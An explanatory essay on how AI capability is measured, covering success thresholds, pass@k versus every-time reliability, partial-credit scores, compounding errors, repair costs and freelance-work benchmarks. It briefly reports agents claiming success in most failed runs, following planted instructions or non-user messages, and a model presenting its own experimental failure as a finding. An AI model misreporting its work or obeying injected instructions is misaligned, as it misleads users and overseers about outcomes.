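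A yes-or-no claim about an AI model's ability therefore needs a second cut-off besides the pass mark for a single attempt. This ability cut-off is the success rate above which the model counts as able. Suppose five successive models succeed on 5%, 20%, 45%, 75% and 95% of attempts. The first model to count as able is the second if the ability cut-off is 10%, the fourth if it is 50%, and the fifth if it is 90%. METR's 50% and 80% thresholds for time horizons are cut-offs of this kind.

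Even with partial credit, it is still unclear whether a model that averages 0.7 can do the task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), gives each run a graded score and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. In its tests, moving the pass mark to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking of agents by how often they passed all three runs. At 0.90, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74, which means that, ignoring ties, about one pair of agents in eight switched order.

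The success rate a model needs to count as able is a convention, but people can have good reasons for where they set it. Suppose a success brings a benefit G, a failure does harm L, and the model succeeds with probability p. Giving the task to the model is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so p must exceed L/(G + L). If the harm from a failure equals the benefit from a success, the cut-off is 50%. If the harm is 19 times as large, the cut-off is 95%. If failures do almost no harm, even a very low success rate may be enough.

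### At least once, or every time

Two formulas describe what happens when a model with success rate p makes k independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

Researchers usually call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

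| Success rate p | At least once in 8 | All 8 | At least once in 300 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | practically 0% | 95% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 43% | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 92% | practically 100% | 5% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 99% | practically 100% | 74% |

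If only one of k attempts must succeed, a model needs a success rate of about 3/k to have a 95% chance of success, which is 1% for 300 attempts. If all 300 must succeed, the model must fail less than once in 5,800 attempts to have the same chance. A sensible cut-off therefore depends on the number of attempts and the purpose, and can range from 1% to 99.98%.

Both formulas apply to a single task with a fixed success rate, and using an average over many tasks in them can be badly misleading. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 tasks from business workflows, with 20 runs per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs. If that had been its success rate on every task, it would have solved practically all of them at least once and practically none all 20 times. It failed all 20 runs on 77 tasks and succeeded in all 20 on 44. Testers need to calculate both figures for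 each task, then average each figure across tasks.

Even for one task, calculating the chance of success over several runs directly from the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. For at least one success, the estimate is too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) instead looks at every possible group of k runs. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimate is 71%. Using the observed 30% directly gives 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. For success every time, the direct calculation is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses it to put GPT-5.2's chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 at 11.75%, although the model did so on only 8.7% of the tasks. The figure is higher because a task with 19 successes out of 20 still counts 36% (0.95^20) as much as a task with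 20.

### Recognising a success

One success in 300 attempts is useful only if someone can find it. If a model succeeds at a rate of p, finding a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs (a + c)/p, where a is the cost of an attempt and c is the cost of checking it. Suppose p is 1% and each attempt costs $1. If a program can check each result for a cent, a success costs $101. If an expert has to spend $100 of her time on each check, a success costs $10,100, so she might as well do the task herself.

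The check also has to be more accurate the less often the model succeeds. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts by this model, it would accept 100 correct results and 99 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted results would be wrong. For a model with a 90% success rate, the same check would accept only about one wrong result for every 900 correct ones.

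Mathematics comes close to the ideal case. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The model proved that the equations describing fluid flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents found the result. OpenAI said, in an account quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that the agents took about 88 hours and that writing the proof in the programming language Lean and checking it took another 17. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness".

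One success is enough here, because a theorem stays proved even if later attempts fail. Mathematicians need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to trust that the model is reliable. The failed attempts cost money but did no other harm. OpenAI ran its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and they produced about 300 billion tokens, roughly 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimates that the total would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes, the problem they solved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

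Putting k = 10,000 into the formula would be a mistake, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and their attempts were therefore far from independent. The whole effort was closer to one very large attempt. A single success of this kind shows that the system could solve the problem on that occasion, but not how often it would solve problems of similar difficulty. What the system achieved unaided is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The answer could change what the result shows about the model's ability, but it wouldn't make the proof wrong.

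An assistant that books travel and pays bills without supervision needs to get each errand right on the first attempt. If it does so 90% of the time, it has a 43% chance of getting through eight errands without a mistake. Its owner can't let it make 300 bookings and keep the best, because every booking spends money. She also may not discover a mistake until she is at the airport, when even a perfect check would come too late to be of much use.

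Asking the assistant whether it succeeded is easy, but not a good check. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending payments and changing passwords. On average, the models claimed success in the final message of 81% of their failed runs.

The same assistant becomes much more useful if its owner can read a draft before it goes out, or if a program can test the result before anything depends on it. Its success rate is still 90%, but a failure now wastes a few minutes instead of causing a missed flight. So whether a low success rate is good enough depends mostly on whether someone can recognise success with little effort, before a failure does harm. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may be as well placed as the mathematicians, because only one attempt has to work, and it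 is often obvious when one does.

### Capability and reliability in AI agents

In 2026, several groups of researchers reported occasional and consistent success separately. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "capability" for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and "reliability" for the chance that all k succeed. It treats reliability as the true measure of whether an agent is ready to work without a human in the loop. In its example, an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 34% chance of handling three requests in a row.

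Researchers define "capability" in different ways. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it for the average success rate, so an agent with a 5% chance of solving each task on any run has a capability of 5%. If capability instead means solving a task at least once in a set number of attempts, the same agent has a capability of 64% with 20 attempts and 95% with about 60. Anyone comparing published capability figures needs to know which definition the researchers used and how many attempts they allowed.

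Models can rank differently depending on how often they must succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, but its estimated chance of solving a task all 20 times was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of solving a task all 20 times, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58%, but second on this stricter measure, at 47%. A company that can check results cheaply and accurately might prefer Kimi-K3, while one that wants to leave an agent unattended would do better with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

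A model's reliability also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, found GLM-5.3-Flash more consistent on one group of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 more consistent on another. In a group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. In another group of 18 tasks, every attempt failed. More attempts might help with the group of 48, but there is little reason to expect them to help with the group of 18.

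Consistency alone does not make an agent good, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. An auditor may care about the steps even when every run succeeds.

A tester who runs each task only once sees none of this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only average success, often from a single run, and rarely saying how many runs they used. Repeated runs can also reveal gradual improvement, even when each run is scored only as a pass or a fail. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the agent, so a task that goes from one success to two counts as progress.

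Lia and Dipta tested whether success in a tidy environment carries over to a messier one. They ran each task once as designed and again with up to four complications: a message in which someone other than the user asked to change the task, planted instructions, a request to alter an unrelated app, and an error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

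Thirteen of the models attempted each task four times. In the messy environment, all 13 had lower success rates, and more of the drop came from tasks they no longer solved in any attempt than from tasks they now solved only some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93% of its runs in the tidy environment, but in the messy one it solved only 44% of the tasks, even counting those it solved just once in four attempts. Retrying would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

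Lia and Dipta call this a loss of capability. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the models keep the ability because they reliably succeed in one set of conditions, the tidy environment. They lack an ability specific to the place where people would use them, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a separate and often more important question. When a message from someone else reached the agents in the messy environment, they followed it in 46% of runs. A tester who applied the definition strictly might discard those runs, on the grounds that the agent was no longer attempting the user's task. Doing so would raise the measured ability and leave the payments sent to the wrong person out of the results.

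## Whether users need the whole task done

An agent that sends the right amount of money to the wrong person has done most of the task correctly, but its user would rather it had done nothing. The main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues rests on cases like this. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei (2023) gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 and wants only 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit doesn't help to test addition, and that any rule for awarding the credit would be arbitrary.

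The argument has three premises:

1. A measure of a capability should track the outcome that people want.
2. For many tasks, an incomplete or nearly correct result has no value.
3. Surrogate metrics, which testers use in place of the outcome itself because they change more smoothly, give credit for such results.

If all three premises are true, smooth progress on a surrogate metric doesn't show that the capability people want is developing smoothly, at least for the tasks the second premise covers. Wei doesn't dispute that edit distance and log-probability improve gradually on some tasks where exact match jumps.

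In support of the first premise, Wei says that benchmarks are in effect an "optimization function" for researchers, who work to improve whatever the benchmark measures. Suppose two versions of a model write 50-token answers. One makes one mistake in every answer. The other gets 60% of its answers fully right and makes five mistakes in each of the rest, an average of two per answer. A developer who goes by token edit distance will choose the first version, even though it never gets an answer fully right.

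That is a good reason to judge a finished model by its success rate, but a weaker reason to ignore other scores during development, because a developer can't use the success rate to choose between models that all score zero. Wei also grants that a smoother metric would be valuable if it could predict success.

The second premise is the most open to challenge. It clearly holds for 15 + 23 but not for some other tasks, so the argument applies only to tasks where the premise holds.

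### When every step has to be right

Barak's post on Windows on Theory gives a reason to think the premise holds for reasoning. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does.

The chance of success is therefore p^L, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain the jumps away. In their account, all L tokens had to be right because the tester chose exact match, whereas in Barak's account the task itself requires it. For example, a proof with one false step may prove nothing, regardless of how it is scored.

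Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to work out how long a task a model can finish. Setting the chance of t correct steps in a row, p^t, equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
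| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Once per-step accuracy is high, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. For a user who needs a 500-step task done, improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 61%, even though the gain is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps and looks there like a sign that progress is running out.

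To test whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words stand for 40 and −15, the total should be 40 after the first turn and 25 after the second. One wrong addition will almost always leave the final total wrong, even if every later addition is right.

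They first tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would do about as well, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate after its nearly perfect start.

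Models that reason before answering did far better. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and searched for the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy is constant along the list, these lengths imply per-step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The three models would score almost the same on a test of single additions, although GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are all 2025 models, and a current agent with a programming tool could total the list with a line of code.

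The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to succeed whatever came before. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models made-up histories in which a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, then measuring accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, because the conversation was long, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long conversations better, but they were still more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

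So errors are not independent, at least in models that answer directly. This affects an all-or-nothing score less than one might expect, because a run has already failed by the time its first mistake can cause a second. The success rate falls because of factors that make the first mistake more likely, such as the length of the conversation. Later mistakes lower the average accuracy per step, so anyone who puts that average into p^t will predict too few successes.

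The formula also assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. If it can, the later mistakes matter much more. A model with 99% accuracy per step that notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes behaves like a model with 99.9% accuracy, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. But when Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total on every turn, the Gemma models improved at first, then ran out of room for text sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

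The running total therefore supports Wei's second premise for long chains in which nobody catches a mistake. It is less clear how much other work is like this, because people who delegate a task usually look at the result.

### Drafts that a person can repair

METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates how useful failed results are in software development. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they stood, including the four that passed the original developers' tests.

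However, METR estimated that a person could bring a change up to standard in 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average, so by these figures a typical failed change would have saved about half an hour. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each change with the human version, which a developer starting the task wouldn't have.

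There is also evidence that such savings can fail to appear. The tasks came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers worked with and without AI tools. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer with the tools. The trial covered every way developers used AI, not just the repair of finished drafts, so it doesn't directly contradict the estimates. But it is a reason not to assume that a draft that looks half finished saves half the work.

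Lijo illustrates the value of a flawed draft with two analysts, who each get an AI-written brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against its source company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The first analyst saved 56 minutes by using a brief that would fail any all-or-nothing test. The second has saved 84 minutes so far, but sent out two wrong figures that someone else will have to deal with.

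How much time a model saves can depend heavily on how long its failed drafts take to fix. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. They estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model, reviewing its output and doing the task by hand if the output wasn't good enough. With GPT-5, the expert would work 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, according to Lijo. Lijo calculates that the same outputs could make the expert up to 3.6 times as fast if failed drafts took no time to fix, since only the time spent reviewing them would then limit the speed-up.

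A nearly correct answer can also leave a user worse off than no answer. A user would reject −2.591 as the sum of 15 and 23 but might well accept 37. In one experiment that Lijo cites, consultants used AI on a task chosen to lie just beyond the model's ability. They finished faster than consultants without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. In Lijo's own experiment, an AI model reviewed briefs that another model had written. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true error rate.

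Lijo offers a way to weigh the time a tool saves against the damage from its errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later (18 divided by 0.03). Partial credit based on closeness to the right answer doesn't account for the time errors take later, and it gives the highest marks to the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

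The research group Epoch AI has graded models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They still count the tasks as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had it come from an employee. They also don't treat 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Even if its report met many of the requirements, someone would have to rerun the experiment.

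Hong and colleagues agree that such outputs can help a person who finds and fixes each mistake. Epoch changed its workflow only when a model could do a task properly. It now partly automates one basic kind of chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. A later round included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

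### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work offers a more direct test of what people will pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Half took the professionals more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work.

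Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because people who reject almost everything will almost always agree.

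In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 0.8%. The difference between six projects and two is too small to rank agents reliably, so Mazeika and colleagues also showed evaluators pairs of AI results and asked which was closer to being acceptable. They turned the answers into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The human professionals' score was fixed at 1,000, and the agents scored between 411 and 509. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means that evaluators would prefer its work about 64% of the time. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, so the agents were improving at projects they still failed.

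The automation rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the index came out. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes the Center for AI Safety made to the agents' setup. It gave them better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision.

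Both kinds of score were useful, at different times. In 2025 the relative scores showed progress that the automation rate could not. They didn't show that clients would soon accept two projects in five, and a client in 2025 had little use for work that had improved but was still unacceptable. Relative scores can also mislead about which model is more useful. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo score than Fable 5.2 on a separate test of knowledge work, but only about half of Fable 5.2's automation rate on the freelance projects. The two tests contain different tasks, so this shows only that a good relative score on one kind of work doesn't guarantee acceptance on another.

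The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took professionals longer. This fits poorly with the idea that a long task is a chain of steps, where each extra hour of work brings more chances to fail. The type of work mattered more than how long it took a person. Agents could finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but not some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

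The way the index treats failures also assumes the second premise. One of its measures is how much less the whole set of projects would cost if the client used the cheapest acceptable method for each. Mazeika and colleagues set the cost of getting a project from an AI at infinity if the client would reject the work. But suppose a professional charges $200, and an agent produces a flawed version for $10 that the professional could fix for $60. The client could then get the finished work for $70, but the index would record no saving.

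How often this happens depends on what is wrong. In 2025, 17.6% of the AI results had corrupted files. These may take minutes to export again if the agent's work still exists. Incomplete work was more common, at 35.7%, though the two groups can overlap. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a client who receives one of those still needs almost the whole video.

A high automation rate would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the projects are well defined and self-contained. A client may want only the finished floor plan, but an architect's employer also needs someone to find out what the client wants.

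### Mathematics with better and worse answers

Many mathematical results are valuable long before anyone reaches the final goal, even though mathematics seems well suited to all-or-nothing scoring. Leonhard Euler and others proved special cases of Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in full. In some problems, success is a matter of degree. For example, mathematicians compete to find elliptic curves of high rank, a whole number that measures how rich a curve's rational solutions are. In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, beating the previous record of at least 28. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so there may be no final success for a test to use as its pass mark.

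Matrix multiplication is another example. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and over the following decades mathematicians brought the exponent down to about 2.37. A test that accepted only the lowest possible exponent would have scored all of these improvements at zero. But lowering the exponent from 2.81 to 2.5 is progress, and a sensible score would reflect that.

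These results were all complete proofs of statements weaker than the final goal, so they don't show that a nearly correct proof is valuable. A valid proof that the exponent is at most 2.37 is worth more than a flawed proof of a lower figure. For work like this, a tester can mark the proof right or wrong and then grade how strong a result it proves.

A flawed proof may still be worth repairing. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 contained a gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed more than a year later. Most of the original argument was sound and worth keeping. But nobody could have known in advance how long the repair would take or whether it was possible, and the theorem remained unproved until the gap was closed.

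### The cost of a repair

The second premise is true when turning a near miss into a success takes at least as long as starting again. If a person would need H minutes to do the task alone, V minutes to check the AI's result and R minutes to repair it, a failed result saves H − V − R minutes. If that is zero or less, the result has no value to someone who wants the task done, and Wei's argument applies. If it is positive, the success rate leaves out a time saving that users would pay for.

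People usually check 15 + 23 by doing the sum again, which gives them the right answer, so a model's answer of 37 saves them no time. In the running-total task, if someone knows that the model added 15 instead of 51 on turn 40, they can correct the final total by adding 36. If nobody knows which turn went wrong, someone has to work through the list from the beginning. Fixing a payment sent to the wrong person may cost more than the payment.

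Usefulness measured by time saved can follow a different curve from either side's graph. Suppose a task takes a person 90 minutes, and six successive models produce results that take 150, 120, 90, 60, 30 and 10 minutes to check and repair. Only the last model's result needs no repair. The success rate is then zero for the first five models and 100% for the last, while the time to check and repair falls steadily from the start. Users save no time with the first three models, because using them takes at least as long as doing the task unaided. With the next three, they save 30, 60 and 80 minutes.

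The effort needed to repair a draft also depends on who repairs it. A developer who knows a project well can fix a code change faster than a newcomer. In the freelance tests, the critic agent lets the AI system repair some of its own drafts before a client sees them, which can raise the success rate even if the first drafts are no better.

How finished a result looks is a poor guide to how much work remains. In one of the freelance projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been rendered from was malformed and had no surface textures. A designer would probably have had to rebuild the model from scratch, though a client who glanced at the picture might have thought the job nearly finished.

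## Whether partial-credit scores measure the ability

The bathroom picture looked nearly finished because an image generator had made it, so a score based on looks would have given the model credit for 3D work it had barely done. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* raises a different worry, that any rule for giving partial credit when a model answers 37 to 15 + 23 would be arbitrary.

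A scoring rule is arbitrary if a tester could just as well have chosen another that ranks the answers differently. It lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to, if the score can rise while the ability stays the same. A rule can have either fault without the other. Everyone might agree that an addition test should give a mark for answering with a number instead of a word, but that mark wouldn't measure the ability to add. Two examiners might disagree about whether a step in a proof deserves two marks or three, even though both would be marking mathematics.

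### One wrong digit

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticise token edit distance, the score under which GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an output of 2724 is one edit away but off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues conclude that edit distance favours answers that look like the target over answers close to it in meaning.

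An output of 9725 is also one edit away, and it is off by 1. The opposite problem arises when the correct answer is a round number, as in 4567 + 5433 = 10000. An output of 9999 shares no digit with 10000, so it is five edits away, the same as a blank answer. An output of 0 is only four edits away because it gets one digit right.

The table also counts edits for a model that reads numbers in chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left.

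| Correct answer | Output | Edits, one digit per token | Edits, three-digit chunks | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 9725 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9724 | 2724 | 1 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 9724 | 9614 | 2 | 1 | 110 |
| 10000 | 9999 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10000 | 9990 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 10000 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10,000 |

Stanford HAI defended partial credit by arguing that exact match treats an answer off by one digit the same as one off by a billion digits. Most readers probably take this to be about the size of the error, which edit distance doesn't measure.

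But the size of the error isn't obviously the right standard either. Adding 4237 and 5487 by hand requires two carries and gives 9724. Forgetting the carry into the tens column gives 9714, and forgetting the carry into the hundreds column gives 9624. These are the same kind of slip, but the first answer is off by 10 and the second by 100. Each is one edit away from the correct answer, and an answer with both slips, 9614, is two edits away. For this sum, edit distance counts slips correctly, and a teacher would probably care more about the slips than about the size of the error.

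Edit distance is a rough count of slips, and it can be far too high when one slip changes several digits. In 4567 + 5433, someone who forgets only the carry from the units column writes 9990, which is four edits away from 10000. Edit distance also doesn't indicate the size of the numerical error.

An average over many sums is more reliable than any single comparison, because a model that gets more digits right probably also makes fewer slips. Quanta Magazine described the finding as larger models predicting "an increasingly correct sequence of digits", and edit distance can establish little more than that. Whether those models were gradually learning to add depends on why their digits improved.

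### Tokens of different sizes

A model's developers choose its tokens before training, and that choice changes the edit count. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how several models split numbers. PaLM and the first two generations of Llama read one digit at a time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the three-digit chunks in the table above. GPT-3's tokens came from a procedure that merges common strings of characters, so 710 might have its own token while 711 does not. If a tester counts edits in those tokens, correcting 711 to 710 could take two edits, while correcting a much larger error could take one.

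When a score counts correct tokens, the effect of one wrong digit depends on how the model's tokenizer splits the number. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 31415926535, which is eleven tokens for Llama 2 and four for GPT-4o. One wrong digit therefore makes 9% of the tokens wrong for Llama 2 and 25% for GPT-4o. Testers can avoid this by counting characters instead of tokens, as Zhou and colleagues did.

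Counting characters makes the score fairer, but tokens also affect how well a model adds. Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Writing the numbers with commas, so that 8302080 became 8,302,080, made the tokens line up from the right, as digits do when people add by hand. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

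When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 did worst on sums where the answer had more digits than either number being added, and got only 8.25% of them right. In nearly all its wrong answers, it wrote the first three digits correctly and the fourth incorrectly, and sometimes got the next few wrong too. At least half the digits were still right, so a partial-credit score would have been far higher than the success rate.

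In this case the higher score would have been a good clue that the model could add. Once the numbers had commas, it missed only 25 of 1,300 problems. A tester who looked only at the success rate on the long answers might have concluded that it could barely add large numbers. But mostly correct digits don't always mean that a model can add.

### Good digits without the calculation

In *Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale*, Buszydlik, Dobiczek and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to multiply 9163 by 3584. It answered 32843072, but the correct product is 32840192. The fifth, sixth and seventh of the eight digits are wrong, and the answer is off by about 0.009%.

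Buszydlik and colleagues had expected mistakes of this kind, because a model might infer the first and last digits of an answer from its training data and make up the rest. A person can do something similar. Rounding the problem to 9,000 × 3,600 gives 32,400,000, and the last digit must be 2 because 3 × 4 = 12. Changing the last digit of the estimate to 2 gives 32400002, which has eight digits, takes four edits to correct, and is off by 1.3%. The person would get half marks for edit similarity and nearly full marks for numerical closeness without doing any long multiplication.

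A model's answers can be very close to correct on average even when many of them are wrong. Buszydlik and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on sums and products of numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. On each of four sets of plainly worded questions, its average numerical error rounded to 0.0%, while its accuracy ranged from 46% to 59%. The model was excellent for rough estimates, but its average error is nearly useless for judging whether it can multiply.

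Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of partial credit and explained what each favours. They trained models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters to add and multiply, and compared reading numbers one digit at a time with reading them in groups of two or three. Exact match was so low for multiplication that it gave them no information. They therefore defined two other scores, where g is the correct answer, o is the output, d is the edit distance in digits and n is the length of the longer number:

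relative error = |log(o/g)|

edit similarity = (n − d)/n

Relative error gives most weight to the leading digits and the length of the answer, while edit similarity rewards answers that look like the correct one, so the two scores can rank wrong answers in opposite orders. If a model outputs 2724 when the correct answer is 9724, the relative error, computed with natural logarithms, is large (1.27), but the edit similarity is 75%. If it outputs 9999 when the correct answer is 10000, the relative error is only 0.0001, but the edit similarity is zero.

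Different scores can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a change helps a model. Buszydlik and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 puzzles with three unknown quantities and asked it to explain each puzzle before solving it. Accuracy was 32.0% with a worked example in the prompt and 27.4% without one. The edit distance was almost the same, at 1.726 with the example and 1.710 without it. The average numerical error was 2,074% with the example and 427% without it. Depending on the score, a developer could conclude that the example helped, made no difference or made the answers about five times worse. All three differences may be due to chance, because there were only 200 questions and a few wildly wrong answers could dominate the average error.

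So the objection that partial-credit scores are arbitrary is partly right, at least for arithmetic. It matters less when different scores lead to the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch to add, and those that read numbers one digit at a time needed less training data under both scores. Since the scores have different biases, their agreement is better evidence than either score alone.

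### What log-likelihood rewards

Log-likelihood is less arbitrary than edit distance. It depends only on the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, so it avoids most of the choices about digits and distances. However, it can still measure something other than the ability in question.

Suppose an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and every sum in a test has a three-digit answer with one token per digit. The log-likelihood of each correct answer is

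3 × ln(1/50,000) ≈ −32.5.

The model then learns that the answers have three digits, and nothing else. It spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits at each position, and the log-likelihood becomes

3 × ln(1/10) ≈ −6.9.

A model that assigns a probability of 1 to every correct answer scores 0, so this model has closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score without using the numbers it is supposed to add. If it learned the format gradually, the graph would show steady improvement on an addition test.

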